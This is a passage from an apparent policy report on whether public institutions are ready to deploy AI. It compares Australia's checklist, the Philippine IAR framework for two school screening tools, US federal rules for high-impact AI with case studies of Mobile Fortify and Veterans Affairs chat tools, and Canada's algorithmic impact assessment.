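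The largest gap is legal authority. The checklist advises agencies to involve legal staff early and refers them to a separate impact assessment, which may reveal legal problems, but none of its own questions covers whether the agency has the power to do what the system will do. None covers how people can appeal either, although the Royal Commission had recommended a clear path to review wherever government automates decisions. Each of the first four stages includes workforce questions, but these concern how change affects staff, and an agency could answer them all without counting the people available to review the system's output.

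The checklist also does little to stop a project that isn't ready. It names the officials who must approve a project only for the stage before the proof of concept. Later it includes the question "Should progress be made to scale-up the AI?" but doesn't specify who decides or which answers would rule out scaling up. An agency could strengthen the checklist by adding legal authority, making that and a few existing items conditions for proceeding, and requiring someone outside the project to confirm the evidence.

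### A model that stalled

The Digital Transformation Agency also publishes scenarios about common difficulties. *Scenario 6* describes a project that stalled, the opposite outcome to Robodebt. An unnamed service team built a model that sorted citizens' complaints and feedback with 85 per cent accuracy. The model needed frequent retraining and updates, but the team's agency required extensive documents and manual approvals for even minor code changes, and its IT division was too busy to modernise this old process.

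If 85 per cent was good enough for sorting complaints, the model passed but the institution was not ready. The agency's guidance treats finding the problem early as a success because it prevented a rushed launch. It advises other agencies to plan AI development and IT modernisation as one programme, with shared staff and a clear route to deployment from the start. Anyone could have compared the expected number of updates with the IT division's workload before building began, so a check on the institution could have saved the team some wasted work, though it would not have changed the decision to hold the model back.

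The scenario shows that adding approvals can make an institution less ready. It is short and anonymous, so it can't show how often this happens, and it leaves out how the delay affected the people whose complaints were waiting. Robodebt needed an independent lawyer's approval before launch, while the complaints team needed a faster way to release small changes. A readiness scale that only counted approvals would have rated the complaints project highly. A better scale would be based on what each approval checks and whether the person who gives it has the time and knowledge to refuse.

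## Two school screening systems in the Philippines and the Institutional Alignment Readiness framework

*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) offers the most direct proposal for assessing a receiving institution. Its Institutional Alignment Readiness (IAR) framework is for judging whether a public institution is ready to use a particular AI system at a particular scope. Unlike an Integration Readiness Level, an IAR review covers the approvals, staff, money and legal basis that a system needs, as well as its data. All three researchers belong to the Education Center for AI Research (ECAIR), the AI unit of the Philippine Department of Education. They drew the framework from two projects in a large public school system, both of which produced promising models but stalled before reaching wider use.

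Legara and colleagues do not name the projects, but two of ECAIR's public tools closely match the descriptions. SIGLA estimates children's height and weight from photographs, and SABAY screens young pupils through short speech activities. The match is an inference, so some details of the public tools may not apply to the cases in the paper.

### Measuring children from photographs

The first system estimates body measurements from ordinary photographs of pupils in the early grades. Schools would use it only for screening, and qualified staff would still assess any child it flagged. After visiting one school, the team had data and an early model within the first two months of the project. Collecting photographs at other schools took more than six more months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at several sites and fit its visits into the school year.

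When Legara and colleagues wrote their paper, about a dozen schools had used the system, which was somewhere between internal validation and a limited pilot. The team still needed photographs from a wider range of places, reliable ways to refer flagged children to qualified staff, and a settled legal basis for offices to share health-related data about pupils.

SIGLA's public history helps explain the delay. ECAIR lists approval for a ten-school pilot in Metro Manila in the third quarter of 2025. By about November the team had reached only one of the ten schools, according to Karl Satinitigan, who worked with it for EdTech Hub, which ran a UK-funded programme to help education ministries build AI tools. ECAIR had supporters at the top of the department, but it had begun in a different department, and many officials did not know who its staff were. The staff came from companies and universities,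 and they did not yet understand the approvals they needed from lower levels of the department. EdTech Hub found allies in the right offices, ran workshops and paid for part of the work, and the team finished all ten schools by March 2026.

No test of the model could have predicted this delay, but someone who asked in advance which offices had to approve a school visit might have predicted much of it.

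In January ECAIR presented the tool to the country's president, and the department wanted to take it straight to the whole public school system, which Satinitigan put at around 20,000 schools. ECAIR had always wanted an intermediate phase. After a session with an outside expert on the cost of storing images securely and maintaining the software at scale, the team argued that it was not ready to go national and pressed for 100 schools first. Its trouble in reaching ten schools strengthened the argument.

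### Listening for early signs of learning difficulty

The second system analyses recordings of pupils speaking and reading aloud for signs of early learning risk. The team had to drop an earlier project because the data it needed were not available. Officials who would use the new tool helped define the problem, but turning their request into a system the department could govern still took a lot of coordination.

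SABAY's published purpose also narrowed. In April 2025, the department described a tool to screen for disabilities in general, according to Manila Bulletin's *DepEd leverages AI to identify disabilities early in schools* (2025). By September, it was a tool to screen for dyslexia and speech sound disorders, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI in Philippine education* (2025). This fits the paper's account of a project that changed direction, though the September announcement gave no reason for the change.

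The speech system reached a limited pilot, and internal reviewers then set conditions for going further. The team had to restrict who could see a child's risk score and write rules to stop staff attaching stigmatising labels to pupils. The team also needed formal referral routes, ethics and consent procedures, limits on how long it kept data, continued monitoring, and a plan for changes of leadership. The reviewers also wanted the system validated against existing screening practice.

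Most of these conditions concern what happens after the model produces a score, and they become harder to meet as screening gets faster. SABAY takes about 14.5 minutes per pupil. Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd expands testing of AI screening tool for Grade 2 pupils* (2026) reports that one of the assessments teachers use now takes up to two hours. A school with 40 pupils in the grade could therefore screen them all in under 10 hours instead of as many as 80. But if 20,000 schools used the tool and it flagged two pupils in each, 40,000 children would need a fuller assessment. At up to two hours each, those assessments could take up to 80,000 hours of staff time before anyone began to help the children.

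### Five dimensions, four stages and three kinds of deficit

Legara and colleagues derived their five dimensions by asking which conditions, if missing, would have ruled out responsible use of these two systems. They list several observable indicators for each dimension. The table gives one for each, with the part of the two cases it fits best.

| Dimension | An observable indicator | In the two cases |
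|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Someone has defined authority to decide on go, pilot or no-go | Months of approvals and coordination for the photograph tool |
| Data ecosystem maturity | The data represent the people the system will serve | Photographs from too few settings; no data for the original speech project |
| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers are available | Referral routes, which both tools needed |
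| Fiscal sustainability | The budget is clear beyond the pilot | A continuity plan for the speech tool |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | A legal basis exists for collecting and sharing the data | Health-related data for the photograph tool; consent for the speech tool |

Reviewers assign one of four stages: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. Legara and colleagues deliberately give no overall score. Reviewers instead decide how each deficit affects the next step. A blocking deficit stops deployment, a scoping deficit limits it to a pilot, and a monitoring deficit lets it proceed while someone tracks the problem. For example, unresolved doubts about the legality of sharing data could be blocking, while insufficient operator training might still allow a pilot with tighter safeguards.

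The benefits agency from the earlier example could use these categories. If its lawyers doubted that it had the power to withhold payments on flagged claims, the deficit would be blocking. Its shortage of caseworkers is a scoping deficit because the agency could still run a pilot. The same shortage would block full deployment, so the category depends on the scope as well as the deficit. If the agency had enough caseworkers but often lost them to other employers, it could go ahead and monitor the length of the queue.

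Legara and colleagues think an agency should carry out the review before it authorises a pilot and revisit it at every later decision. The review team would include technical leads, compliance experts, frontline operators and someone from outside. A companion essay, *When the AI Is Ready, But the Institution Is Not*, explains that the review should come this early because continuing becomes the default once an organisation has spent money and its leaders have attached themselves to a project. SIGLA shows how early this can happen. In February 2026, with the ten-school pilot still unfinished, the department presented the tool at a summit in India as saving around 34,000 teachers a total of about 60,000 hours a year (less than two hours each), according to GMA News' *DepEd showcases Filipino-led AI systems at global summit in India*.

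SIGLA's history is somewhat at odds with this advice, since the pilot provided the best evidence against a national launch. A review beforehand could have listed the approvals but probably not shown how long they would take. The field study in Thai clinics was useful for the same reason. A sensible agency would settle the blocking questions before a pilot and use the pilot to measure the rest.

### When one condition depends on another

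The dimensions depend on one another. For the photograph tool, regulatory readiness came before data readiness, because the team had to establish the legal basis, approvals and coordination for sharing health-related data before it could collect a representative set of photographs. For the speech tool, rules on ethics, consent and data retention determined which frontline staff could lawfully see the risk scores. The department had to know who would receive a score before it could design a referral route that set out what that person should do with it.

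This affects how an agency should read its results. Suppose a review finds weak data, weak oversight and an unsettled legal basis. All three might persist because one data-sharing agreement is unsigned. Hiring reviewers would then do little good until somebody signed it. A useful review would record, for each deficit, which other one has to be resolved first.

The World Bank's *Scaling AI in Education Systems* proposes a similar order. Its first layer consists of trusted data and institutional foundations, and its second of applications. Financing and operations appear in the third layer, which supports growth. The companion essay to the IAR paper would address funding sooner, because a permanent service needs a budget even if enthusiasm was enough to run the pilot.

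### How much the two cases prove

Legara and colleagues claim that the conditions in their framework are relevant to decisions, and that ordinary model evaluation would have missed them. The first claim is easy to accept for these two projects, because the researchers built the framework from the conditions that had held the projects back, so it should explain them. All three researchers also work for the unit whose projects they describe, which gives them detailed knowledge but also a reason to blame delays on approvals when the model may have been at fault.

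Legara and colleagues call both systems technically viable or promising but report no accuracy figures for either, so it is less clear than the paper's title suggests whether the models had passed their own tests. The reviewers demanded that the team check the speech tool against existing screening, which is further model evaluation. In April 2026, schools in Metro Manila were still running SIGLA alongside manual measurement to validate its accuracy, according to Daily Tribune's *DepEd pilots AI tool to speed up nutrition screening, cut teacher workload* (2026). The department said wider use would depend on the validation results and operational readiness.

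The narrow training data are the hardest problem to classify. The team held back the photograph tool partly because its data covered too few of the settings in which pupils live. An outside tester could have found this weakness without knowing anything about the department, by reading a description of the dataset or trying the model on photographs from other regions, so it counts as a fault in the model by the test applied to earlier cases. But the remedy was institutional, because the team could not get the missing photographs, for training or testing, until other offices let it into more schools. A model evaluation would have correctly found that the tool was unproven outside a few schools, and an institutional review would have added the reason it was likely to stay that way.

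The two projects are therefore only partly cases of a sound model in an unready institution. Good model evaluation alone should have kept either one from going national. The institutional conditions mattered more to what the department did next. To expand, ECAIR needed to collect more photographs, but it also had to budget for explaining the tool to teachers and parents and for reaching schools far from Metro Manila.

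SIGLA's move from 10 schools to 100 is still the best evidence that institutional readiness can change a decision. Senior officials wanted a national launch, and the team used its experience of approvals and costs to argue for a smaller one. But this evidence comes from one participant, who worked for a partner organisation with an interest in the project's success, and ECAIR already wanted an intermediate phase before the pressure began. Satinitigan's account also doesn't mention IAR. The team apparently argued from experience, and the framework would help a team that doesn't yet have that experience.

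The speech case raises a similar doubt, because the internal reviewers identified the missing conditions through the department's existing process. That process already required documentation of the project and the model, an impact assessment, and authorisation before wider rollout. Legara and colleagues concede that their framework mostly makes familiar concerns easier to see. They argue convincingly that a description of a model cannot show whether a school has anyone to refer a child to, but other tools also address the institution. The Data Integration Support Center's *AI Readiness Review*, written for US public agencies, covers organisational readiness and has a companion checklist for individual uses, and Australia's checklist covers funding, training and approval. IAR differs mainly in tying its questions to one system and one scope, and in sorting the answers by their effect on the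 decision.

### Missing thresholds and missing tests

The paper leaves open how bad a deficit must be before it blocks a project. Legara and colleagues say that two cases cannot justify universal cut-offs, weights, or a rule on whether strength in one dimension may make up for weakness in another. But they also claim that each of the five dimensions is independently necessary, which, if strictly true, would mean that strength elsewhere could never compensate. The evidence is also uneven. The paper barely mentions money in either case, although SIGLA's later history suggests that it matters.

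Without thresholds, two review teams could agree on every fact and still reach different decisions. SABAY is a current example. The department plans to introduce it nationwide in 2027 after tests in 10 schools across five regions, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd to expand AI tools for early screening, dropout prevention in 2027* (2026). The SIGLA pilot also covered ten schools, which ECAIR thought too few to justify a national rollout. Treating SABAY differently may be reasonable, since its schools are spread over more of the country and the department was expanding its tests in November 2026. But IAR gives reviewers no threshold for deciding whether ten schools are enough. The reviewers' conditions offer a more practical test. Before the rollout, the department should be able to name the people in each region who will receive flagged pupils and say how many pupils they can take each month.

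The framework also leaves out conditions that seem to have mattered to SIGLA. Legara and colleagues exclude political will and public trust because a project team can't easily assess or change them. Yet the pilot stalled partly because officials did not know ECAIR, and the push for 20,000 schools came when the government was troubled by corruption scandals and looking for a success. A project team can't remove such pressure, but a gate could include a record of who is asking for the faster timetable and who has the authority to refuse.

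No outside team appears to have tested the framework. Legara and colleagues write that independent teams would have to repeat the work in other sectors and countries before anyone could recommend the framework for general use. Another reason for caution is that measures with similar names can give quite different results. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), from the Inter-American Development Bank, found average correlations of only 33 to 47 per cent between major rankings of countries' AI readiness and governance. The comparison is loose because those rankings measure whole countries.

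ECAIR could begin a better test of the framework with its own projects. By September 2025 it had handed over SALIKSEEK, a tool that lets education staff search official data, to the offices that would run it. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes could rate SALIKSEEK, SIGLA, SABAY and several other projects from the documents available before each decision. If projects that reached their users scored no better than those that stalled, the framework would have little value for guiding decisions. If they scored higher, and separate teams gave the same projects similar ratings, an agency would have reason to rely on it.

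The nearest outside evidence comes from the United States. *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment* (dos Santos and Mosconi, 2026) analysed 1,757 entries in the federal government's inventory of AI uses. Agencies reported that an internal review had approved most of these uses, but they reported substantial safeguards for only a small fraction. Uses with this superficial approval were more likely to be deployed, while those with substantial safeguards were less likely to be. The capacity to implement a system was the strongest predictor of operational use.

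These are correlations, and agencies may add more safeguards to systems that are riskier or less finished. Still, the correlations are consistent with the view that conditions inside an institution influence what it deploys. They are also a reason for caution about IAR's own indicators. An agency can produce a "documented approval pathway" much more easily than it can provide a qualified reviewer with time to work, so a review that gave both equal weight would give too much credit for paperwork.

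### Readiness of the provider

An institution can have its law, staff and budget in order and still depend on a provider that cannot maintain the system. Legara and colleagues propose a matching check on the provider, the developer or team that delivers the system. The check would cover whether the provider can maintain and retrain the model, support audits, respond to incidents, and pass on its knowledge when staff or contracts change. They leave the details for later work.

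The benefits agency would need this check as much as the one on its caseworkers. If the government changed the housing rules in April and the vendor took until September to update the model, reviewers would spend five months on flags based on the old rules. The agency should know the vendor's usual update time before signing the contract, which should give it the right to inspect the system's records. Dos Santos and Mosconi link governance failures to agencies' limited control over vendors' systems and limited access to them. An agency without that access could not investigate a wrongly flagged claim, however many caseworkers it had.

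In the Philippine cases, the provider was part of the same department as the schools, which makes access easier but does not ensure that the staff stay. Satinitigan said that experts like ECAIR's are hard to find and easily lost to companies that pay more, and that he made it a private mission to keep the team working on SIGLA. He also reported a warning that the team's chosen programming language could become expensive to maintain at scale. Even with a budget and trained teachers, a school system would struggle if the few people who understood the model left while it was still being extended to more schools.

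## United States federal rules for high-impact AI: conditions, waivers and compliance

The Philippine framework is only advice, but US federal agencies work under binding conditions and, after a set date, had to stop using AI systems that fell short. The conditions come from a memorandum by Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which officials usually call M-25-21, directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to follow seven minimum practices wherever a system could seriously affect people's rights or safety.

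OMB added to these rules in December 2025 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which covers the large language models that agencies buy and applies alongside M-25-21. Vendors must now supply system cards and benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Agencies therefore get more information about models, but most checks on the agencies themselves still come from M-25-21.

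### Which uses count as high-impact

An AI use is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on civil liberties, health, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs and public services. A use can be high-impact even if a human approves every decision.

Vought also listed 15 kinds of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud. The benefits agency's use of AI in the earlier example would be on this list if the agency were federal. To rebut the presumption, an official must explain in writing why a particular use doesn't meet the definition and notify the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official responsible for AI.

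Many of these decisions depend on the words "principal basis". The Biden administration's rules covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Suppose a caseworker sees a model's flag, reads the claim file and withholds a payment. The flag clearly influenced the decision, so the older wording would probably cover the model. Under the new wording, the agency could argue that the file was the principal basis and that the flag only prompted the caseworker to read it.

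The definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt worked that way, so the seven practices probably wouldn't apply to a US version of it. They also don't apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems, and the military has separate rules for weapons.

### The seven minimum practices

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it mainly checks |
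|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce risks | Model |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data quality, costs and effects on rights; obtain an independent review and a signature from the person who accepts the risk | Both |
| Monitoring | Look for falling performance, harm to the public, and changes in the data or setting | Both |
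| Training | Train and assess operators on the particular system | Agency |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable | Agency |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Agency |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Agency |

Only the first practice mainly tests the model, and even that test covers real-world outcomes. The US government therefore already checks the receiving institution in its most serious uses of AI. Each practice is also a blocking condition, because an agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that doesn't comply with it.

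The conditions are much vaguer about how much human oversight is enough. The benefits agency could train its caseworkers, give a manager the power to switch the model off and open an appeals office. It could then report that it had human oversight, even though its caseworkers still could not review most of the flagged claims. A reviewer who took the word "suitable" seriously would object, but the practices do not require anyone to compare the number of flagged claims with the number staff can review.

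The rules are also weak on legal authority. Chief AI Officers must help ensure that AI complies with the law, and the largest agencies must include lawyers on their AI governance boards. But none of the seven practices requires proof that the agency has the power to act on a system's output. The independent reviewer also comes from inside the agency, and the only requirement is that they did not help develop the system. By contrast, Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt wanted ministers to know whether a central legal office agreed with a department's own legal advice.

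### The deadline and the ways around it

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the practices for every high-impact use. Vought provided no procedure for extending the deadline. An agency that wanted to keep a system without meeting every condition had three other options:

| Option | Practices it removes | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that the use is not high-impact | All seven | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer if OMB presumes the use to be high-impact | Written reasons, which OMB can request |
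| Run it as a pilot of limited scale and duration | All seven, though the agency should apply them where practicable | Chief AI Officer | Central record of the certification |
| Grant a waiver | One or more named practices | Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision | Written risk assessment, report to OMB within 30 days, annual renewal |

Agencies may waive a practice only if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Some agencies are stricter. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

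Reclassifying a system as not high-impact removes more conditions than a waiver does and creates less continuing work. An agency that can plausibly argue that a system only supports a decision therefore has little reason to seek a waiver, which it would have to renew every year. This makes a low number of waivers poor evidence that agencies are meeting the conditions. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish summaries of both waivers and reclassifications, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) sets a publication date only for waivers.

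Chief AI Officers' control over waivers and pilots can also conflict with their duty under M-25-21 to champion AI in their agencies. MeriTalk reported that a White House fact sheet described them as "change agents and AI advocates". BP required 15 signatures for a waiver, some from independent verifiers. That would be excessive for most software, but one signature from an official whose job includes promoting AI offers much less protection.

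### What happened at the deadline

Agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in their 2025 inventories, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings counted 445 of them, or 12.3 per cent, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215, the most of any agency, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*.

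Another 110 uses were on OMB's presumed list, but agencies had decided they were not high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), which rebuilt the figures from OMB's data. Adding these to the 445 gives 555 uses, of which agencies had exempted about one in five. The share was nearly half at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose January inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but exempt, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

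Brookings also found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required risk information. It published this figure on 15 April, when several agencies had only just updated their inventories and others had not, so it may describe the situation before the deadline better than after it. An agency with missing information may still have done the required work, but outsiders can't check.

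There is no public government-wide count of how many uses complied, received waivers or stopped at the deadline. The nearest substitute is a survey of 28 agencies in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which combined their replies with their published inventories:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the nine risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
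| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use; had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring and independent review as unfinished |
| State | Had two high-impact uses with no information on appeals; retired a third after a pilot |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met every condition for its one deployed high-impact use; reclassified another system |
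| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had not published an updated inventory |

The deadline had some effect, since Veterans Affairs withdrew four systems from use and Labor stopped an unstated number. But the reasons are mostly missing, so it is impossible to tell whether a system stopped because of a poor model, an unready agency or a lack of users. FedScoop found one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy. The waiver exempted a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the department had not classed the tool as high-impact.

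DHS published its update in late July, nearly four months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had filled in most of the missing risk information for its high-impact uses. It had also made other changes:

- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason, and erased the risk information it had already published.
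- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its licence-plate reader back to pilot status, though the tool had been operational since September 2025. It also deleted the risk entries, which had all read "in-progress".
- ICE retired a score that estimated whether immigrants awaiting a decision might abscond, which it had used since 2019, and a résumé-screening tool launched in January.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact but recorded that an appeals process did not apply.

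An agency can have a good reason to change a label. For example, DHS explained that another tool, used to search visa records, was not the principal basis for any decision. The change for the licence-plate reader is harder to defend, because the pilot exemption is for systems of limited scale and duration, and ICE had already put the reader into operation.

Agencies also had a poor record of meeting earlier AI requirements. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho looked for public evidence that the government had carried out 45 requirements from two executive orders and a 2020 law, and found it for fewer than 40 per cent. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published an inventory of their AI uses, including some known to use machine learning. GAO later found most of the inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

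Publication has improved since then, but a completed form can also be misleading, because an agency could move from missing information to full compliance by answering the questions, with little change in how it treats the public. Seven of the nine risk questions that OMB asks about a deployed high-impact use are multiple choice. In one, for example, OMB asks whether an appeals process exists, but not how many people have used it or how long they waited. The inventory may also omit systems. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses, but GAO found in 2026 that it had not consistently disclosed its AI uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*.

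### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration agents use to identify people in the field. An agent photographs a face or captures fingerprints, and the app compares them with government records. DHS's stated purpose for the app is to help officers who have limited information and would otherwise have to search several systems, according to DHS AI Explorer's *Mobile Fortify*, a copy of the department's inventory entry. CBP developed the app, and ICE also uses it.

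The dates show how the checks fell behind the deployment:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2025 | Date on the app's privacy threshold analysis |
| 3 April 2025 | OMB issues M-25-21 |
| May 2025 | CBP and ICE begin to use the app |
| 26 June 2025 | The news site 404 Media reveals ICE's use of it |
| January 2026 | DHS lists the app as high-impact, with several practices unfinished at ICE |
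| 3 April 2026 | Deadline for all seven practices |
| Late July 2026 | DHS updates its inventory |

A privacy threshold analysis is an initial review of whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment (Biometric Update, *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*). Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025) lists the threshold analysis for ICE's facial recognition app, along with a leaked e-mail telling officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know. In a coalition letter, the privacy group EPIC (2025) objected that ICE had never done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app, although the threshold analysis recorded that one was required.

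By January 2026, agents had used Mobile Fortify for about eight months. According to its inventory entry, ICE had not completed the AI impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. It was still developing a way to monitor for privacy violations and other harm, and it had neither a suitable fail-safe nor an appeals process. Under M-25-21, agencies must complete an impact assessment before they deploy a high-impact system, but they also had a year to document the required practices. ICE launched the app a month into that year without first completing the assessment.

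If ICE had still not met the conditions on 3 April and had no waiver, it should have stopped using the app. FedScoop still described Mobile Fortify as in use at DHS after that date. Its report on the July update doesn't single out the app, so it doesn't show which of the missing practices ICE had completed by then. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) described a DHS document with plans to give local police face-recognition technology used by federal immigration agents. M-25-21 calls for a new assessment when there is a large change in a system's context or scope, much as NASA requires equipment to requalify for a new environment.

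Most of what ICE lacked was institutional. A more accurate app would wrongly identify fewer people, but those people would still need a way to contest the match, which a benchmark can't provide. OMB's form doesn't ask for an error rate, so it doesn't show how often the app is wrong on the street or whether the model itself was sound. Officials knew well before the deadline that the conditions were unmet. The check identified the problem, but the app stayed in use while ICE worked on a fix.

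### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health-care branch of Veterans Affairs, allows staff to use two chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' health information. Clinicians were already using them when the department's inspector general opened a review on 14 October 2025. In a sample of staff prompts, the most common clinical tasks were drafting notes and summarising patients' care, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Report Highlights Governance Issues With AI Chat Tools*.

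VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 15 January before the inspector general had finished the work, warned of a potential risk to patient safety. VHA had authorised the tools without coordinating with its National Center for Patient Safety, and had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI, according to *VA's AI Tools Lack Patient Safety Oversight, Watchdog Warns*. The department's AI leaders had met the safety centre only once, TechTarget reported, and the department had not designated the tools as high-impact.

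Testing the model can't replace a system for tracking errors. Suppose a tool leaves an allergy out of one summary in 2,000, and 10,000 clinicians each use it for ten summaries a day. The tool would make about 50 of these errors a day, but each clinician would encounter one roughly every 200 working days. A clinician who caught the error would correct it and probably think no more about it. The hospital system would notice the pattern only if clinicians reported such errors to someone who compared them.

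VHA was piloting another product, Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts clinical notes, with a feedback loop and a means to detect patterns, according to FedScoop. The chat tools could do some of the same work but lacked those safeguards, perhaps because they were general office software and the scribe was plainly medical. OMB's reporting rules may encourage this distinction. Agencies can report common uses such as first drafts and summaries collectively, but they must report any high-impact use individually. The same product may summarize both long reports and a patient's medication, but a mistake in the medication summary could injure someone.

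The VA Office of Inspector General published its final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, on 11 June 2026. The report recommended that the department strengthen oversight, involve the patient safety programmes, and manage the tools' risks as it does for high-impact AI. After the January warning, the department had added safeguards by increasing contact between its AI officials and the safety centre, but it was still using both tools in June.

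The inspector general identified a potential risk and could show that the reporting system was missing without pointing to an injured patient, so the case is a good example of what a check on the institution can find. It also shows a limit of the compliance figures. Veterans Affairs had one of the best records in April, with every risk field completed for 90 uses, but those figures covered only the systems the department itself had classified as high-impact.

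### Fewer barriers and local discretion

The government justifies lighter rules by arguing that delay also harms the public. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". M-25-21 therefore tells agencies to let trained officials accept risks at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the programme's results. Such officials know how staff use a system and can fix a problem without waiting for headquarters.

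Brookings offers some support, finding that federal agencies have a risk-averse culture and that nearly 60 per cent of the uses with known status were still in a pilot or an earlier stage. The Australian complaints model stalled because every small change needed manual approval, and a similar rule would not help federal agencies. But Brookings also blamed a shortage of skilled staff, unpredictable costs and low public trust. Removing approvals would not help with any of these and could lower public trust further.

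Critics reply that the conditions are neither new nor partisan. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024. He argued that without these practices, some of the riskiest tools have no "real oversight". GAO would go further, at least on privacy. It found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of the ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

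The Veterans Affairs review provides the most direct evidence on this dispute. The inspector general found that the department's efforts to reduce "unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight", in line with M-25-21, may have added vulnerabilities. The finding is cautious and covers only one department, but it concerns the kind of local judgement that the government's case depends on. The department's AI officials had barely consulted its own patient safety centre, which had the expertise they needed.

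Agencies could keep most of this discretion if someone outside the project had to confirm each decision to exempt a presumed high-impact use. An exemption matters more than any single waiver because it removes every condition at once. Canada leaves less to local judgement by tying the required approvals to an assessed level of impact.

The range of uses that count as high-impact is still changing. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the federal government, advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Under M-25-21, agencies must presume that pre-employment screening is high-impact, and ICE had labeled its own résumé-screening tool that way in January. An agency that follows the new advice would not need a waiver to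 run a similar tool without an impact assessment or an appeals process.

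## Canada's directive: requirements that rise with the impact of a decision

Canadian federal departments must score an automated decision system before they use it, and the score determines how much review, training and senior approval the system needs. The Treasury Board, a committee of Cabinet ministers, set these rules in its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The board's secretariat runs the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire that produces the score. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to make systems more transparent, strengthen senior accountability and improve testing, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

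The directive covers more systems than the US minimum practices do. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023 text) applies to any technology that assists or replaces human judgement in an administrative decision, meaning an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes software that only follows written rules, so a system like Robodebt would have needed an assessment in Canada. CBSA's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025), which Canada's border agency published in December 2025, covers a rule-based system that calculates duties and taxes on imports.

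The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that the rules apply even when an officer makes the final decision with a system's help. A US agency can argue that a model's flag was not the "principal basis" for a decision, but that argument would not exempt a Canadian department from the rules.

### From answers to a level

A department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publishes the final version. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The 2026 version of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures that reduce the risk:

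| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** |

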